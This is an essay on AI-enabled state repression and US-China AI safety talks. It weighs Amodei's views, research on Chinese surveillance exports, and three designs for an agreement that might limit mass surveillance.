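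A balance of power between countries would not protect people from their own governments. Amodei argues that several governments could each have powerful AI, with none able to defeat the others, and each could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI. An agreement that kept the peace between the United States and China could therefore leave Chinese citizens worse off.

Chinese policing is still far from this. Police databases are fragmented, there are too many false alarms, and officers still have to knock on doors. AI also doesn't settle who succeeds Xi, though it might help a leader find disloyal officials before they act. The argument is about systems that nobody has built yet, but so are most arguments about losing control of AI, and it would be inconsistent to accept those while dismissing this one as speculation.

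*‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), by ASPI researchers in The Strategist, argues that the term should include protection from governments, which the usual definition leaves out. It calls on democracies to restrict exports of surveillance technology, keep politically filtered models out of public procurement and protect the researchers who test AI systems. It also warns that companies in open societies could follow the same path as Chinese ones if only profit guides them.

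### Which governments does the argument cover?

If AI-enabled repression is a catastrophic risk, it is a risk in every country whose government has the tools for it. Amodei accepts this. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, democracies second, and AI companies, by implication including his own, fourth. He would forbid democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and wants an international taboo against the worst abuses.

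The work of Amodei's own company complicates this point. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified US networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. It concludes that Amodei's products could help strengthen autocracy at home, though this would not strictly breach the limits he has set. An American negotiator who asked Beijing to give up mass surveillance would also have to say what Washington would give up.

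Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to Amodei's conclusion that democracies must stay ahead in AI. It argues that competition between great powers is reckless if AI is as dangerous as he believes, and that a government's authoritarianism at home does not make it a threat to other countries. The first point is strong, but the second leaves out the people living under that government, whom Amodei expects to suffer most.

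Caplan's argument can also count against ambitious safety agreements. He warned that exaggerated fear of disaster might become the excuse for a world government, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. An incident hotline is far from a world government, but an international body with the power to search any data centre and shut down any computer would be closer to one. People who fear permanent dictatorship should ask who would control such a body.

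### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology?

Exports weaken the claim that Chinese surveillance is purely an internal matter. Beraja and colleagues, the economists who studied face recognition and protest inside China, also compiled 1,636 AI export deals involving 136 importing countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Chinese companies made 201 deals for face-recognition AI, compared with 128 for American companies.

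Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists did not find the same pattern in AI bought from the United States or in other advanced technology from China. Imports also tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyer's political institutions.

That does not prove that the cameras caused the decline. A government that is already becoming more repressive may seek out cameras, and would perhaps have bought them elsewhere if China had refused. The study also counts deals rather than equipment, so it gives a small trial the same weight as a national network, and its data predate police access to today's language models.

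Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance technology in at least 75 of 176 countries in 2019. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Many of the countries using the technology were democracies, and having it does not prove that a government abuses it. More recently, leaked files from Geedge Networks link the company's internet monitoring and censorship systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The files are detailed but cover only one supplier, so they cannot show how fast the whole trade is growing.

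### Three ways to design an agreement

Negotiators could leave rights out, discuss them separately or write a limit on surveillance into the agreement itself.

| Design | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow technical agreement | The best chance of Chinese and American signatures, with terms that engineers can apply | It does nothing for people under surveillance |
| A narrow agreement, with parallel talks on rights | Rights stay on the agenda without putting the safety deal at risk | The talks may achieve nothing, since nothing depends on them |
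| A clause against mass surveillance | It treats repression as a shared danger and gives victims a text to cite | One or both governments would probably refuse it, and inspectors could hardly check it |

Discussing human rights alongside arms control has a respectable precedent. Before signing the medium-range missile treaty with Gorbachev in 1987, President Ronald Reagan promised to put human rights high on the agenda of the same summit. JTA reported that 7,250 Jews had left the Soviet Union so far that year, the most since 1981. But Gorbachev was already reforming and wanted better relations. The European Union has held about 40 rounds of human rights talks with China since 1995, and human rights groups have long complained that they achieve very little.

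Parallel talks would need pressure from outside the safety agreement, and some already exists. The United States restricted exports to Hikvision, Megvii and other Chinese companies in 2019 over their role in Xinjiang, and since 2022 it has blocked goods from the region unless importers prove that no forced labour was involved. Beijing resents these measures, but it still agreed to the AI dialogue in September 2026. Governments can evidently penalise repression and negotiate about AI at the same time, at least while the agreement requires so little.

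China has already approved a voluntary clause against mass surveillance at UNESCO, but a binding one would be harder to achieve. It would have to define mass surveillance, and whoever enforced it would need access to police databases, because satellite images can reveal a large AI data centre but not a list of petitioners on an office computer. If the clause were vague, Beijing could sign it, change nothing and cite its signature as evidence of good conduct.

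Limiting exports would be easier to check because foreign tenders, company records and the equipment itself provide evidence outside China. It would also avoid the argument about internal affairs. But the governments that buy the equipment would object, and American companies would have to accept the same limits.

Protection for engineers who report dangerous projects is the right that fits most naturally into a safety agreement, because inspectors need it anyway. It would help far fewer people than a ban on mass surveillance, and Beijing's secrecy laws might rule out even this protection. But if Beijing refused to let its engineers speak to inspectors about escaped models, other governments would know before signing that they would have to rely on equipment and satellites to catch violations.
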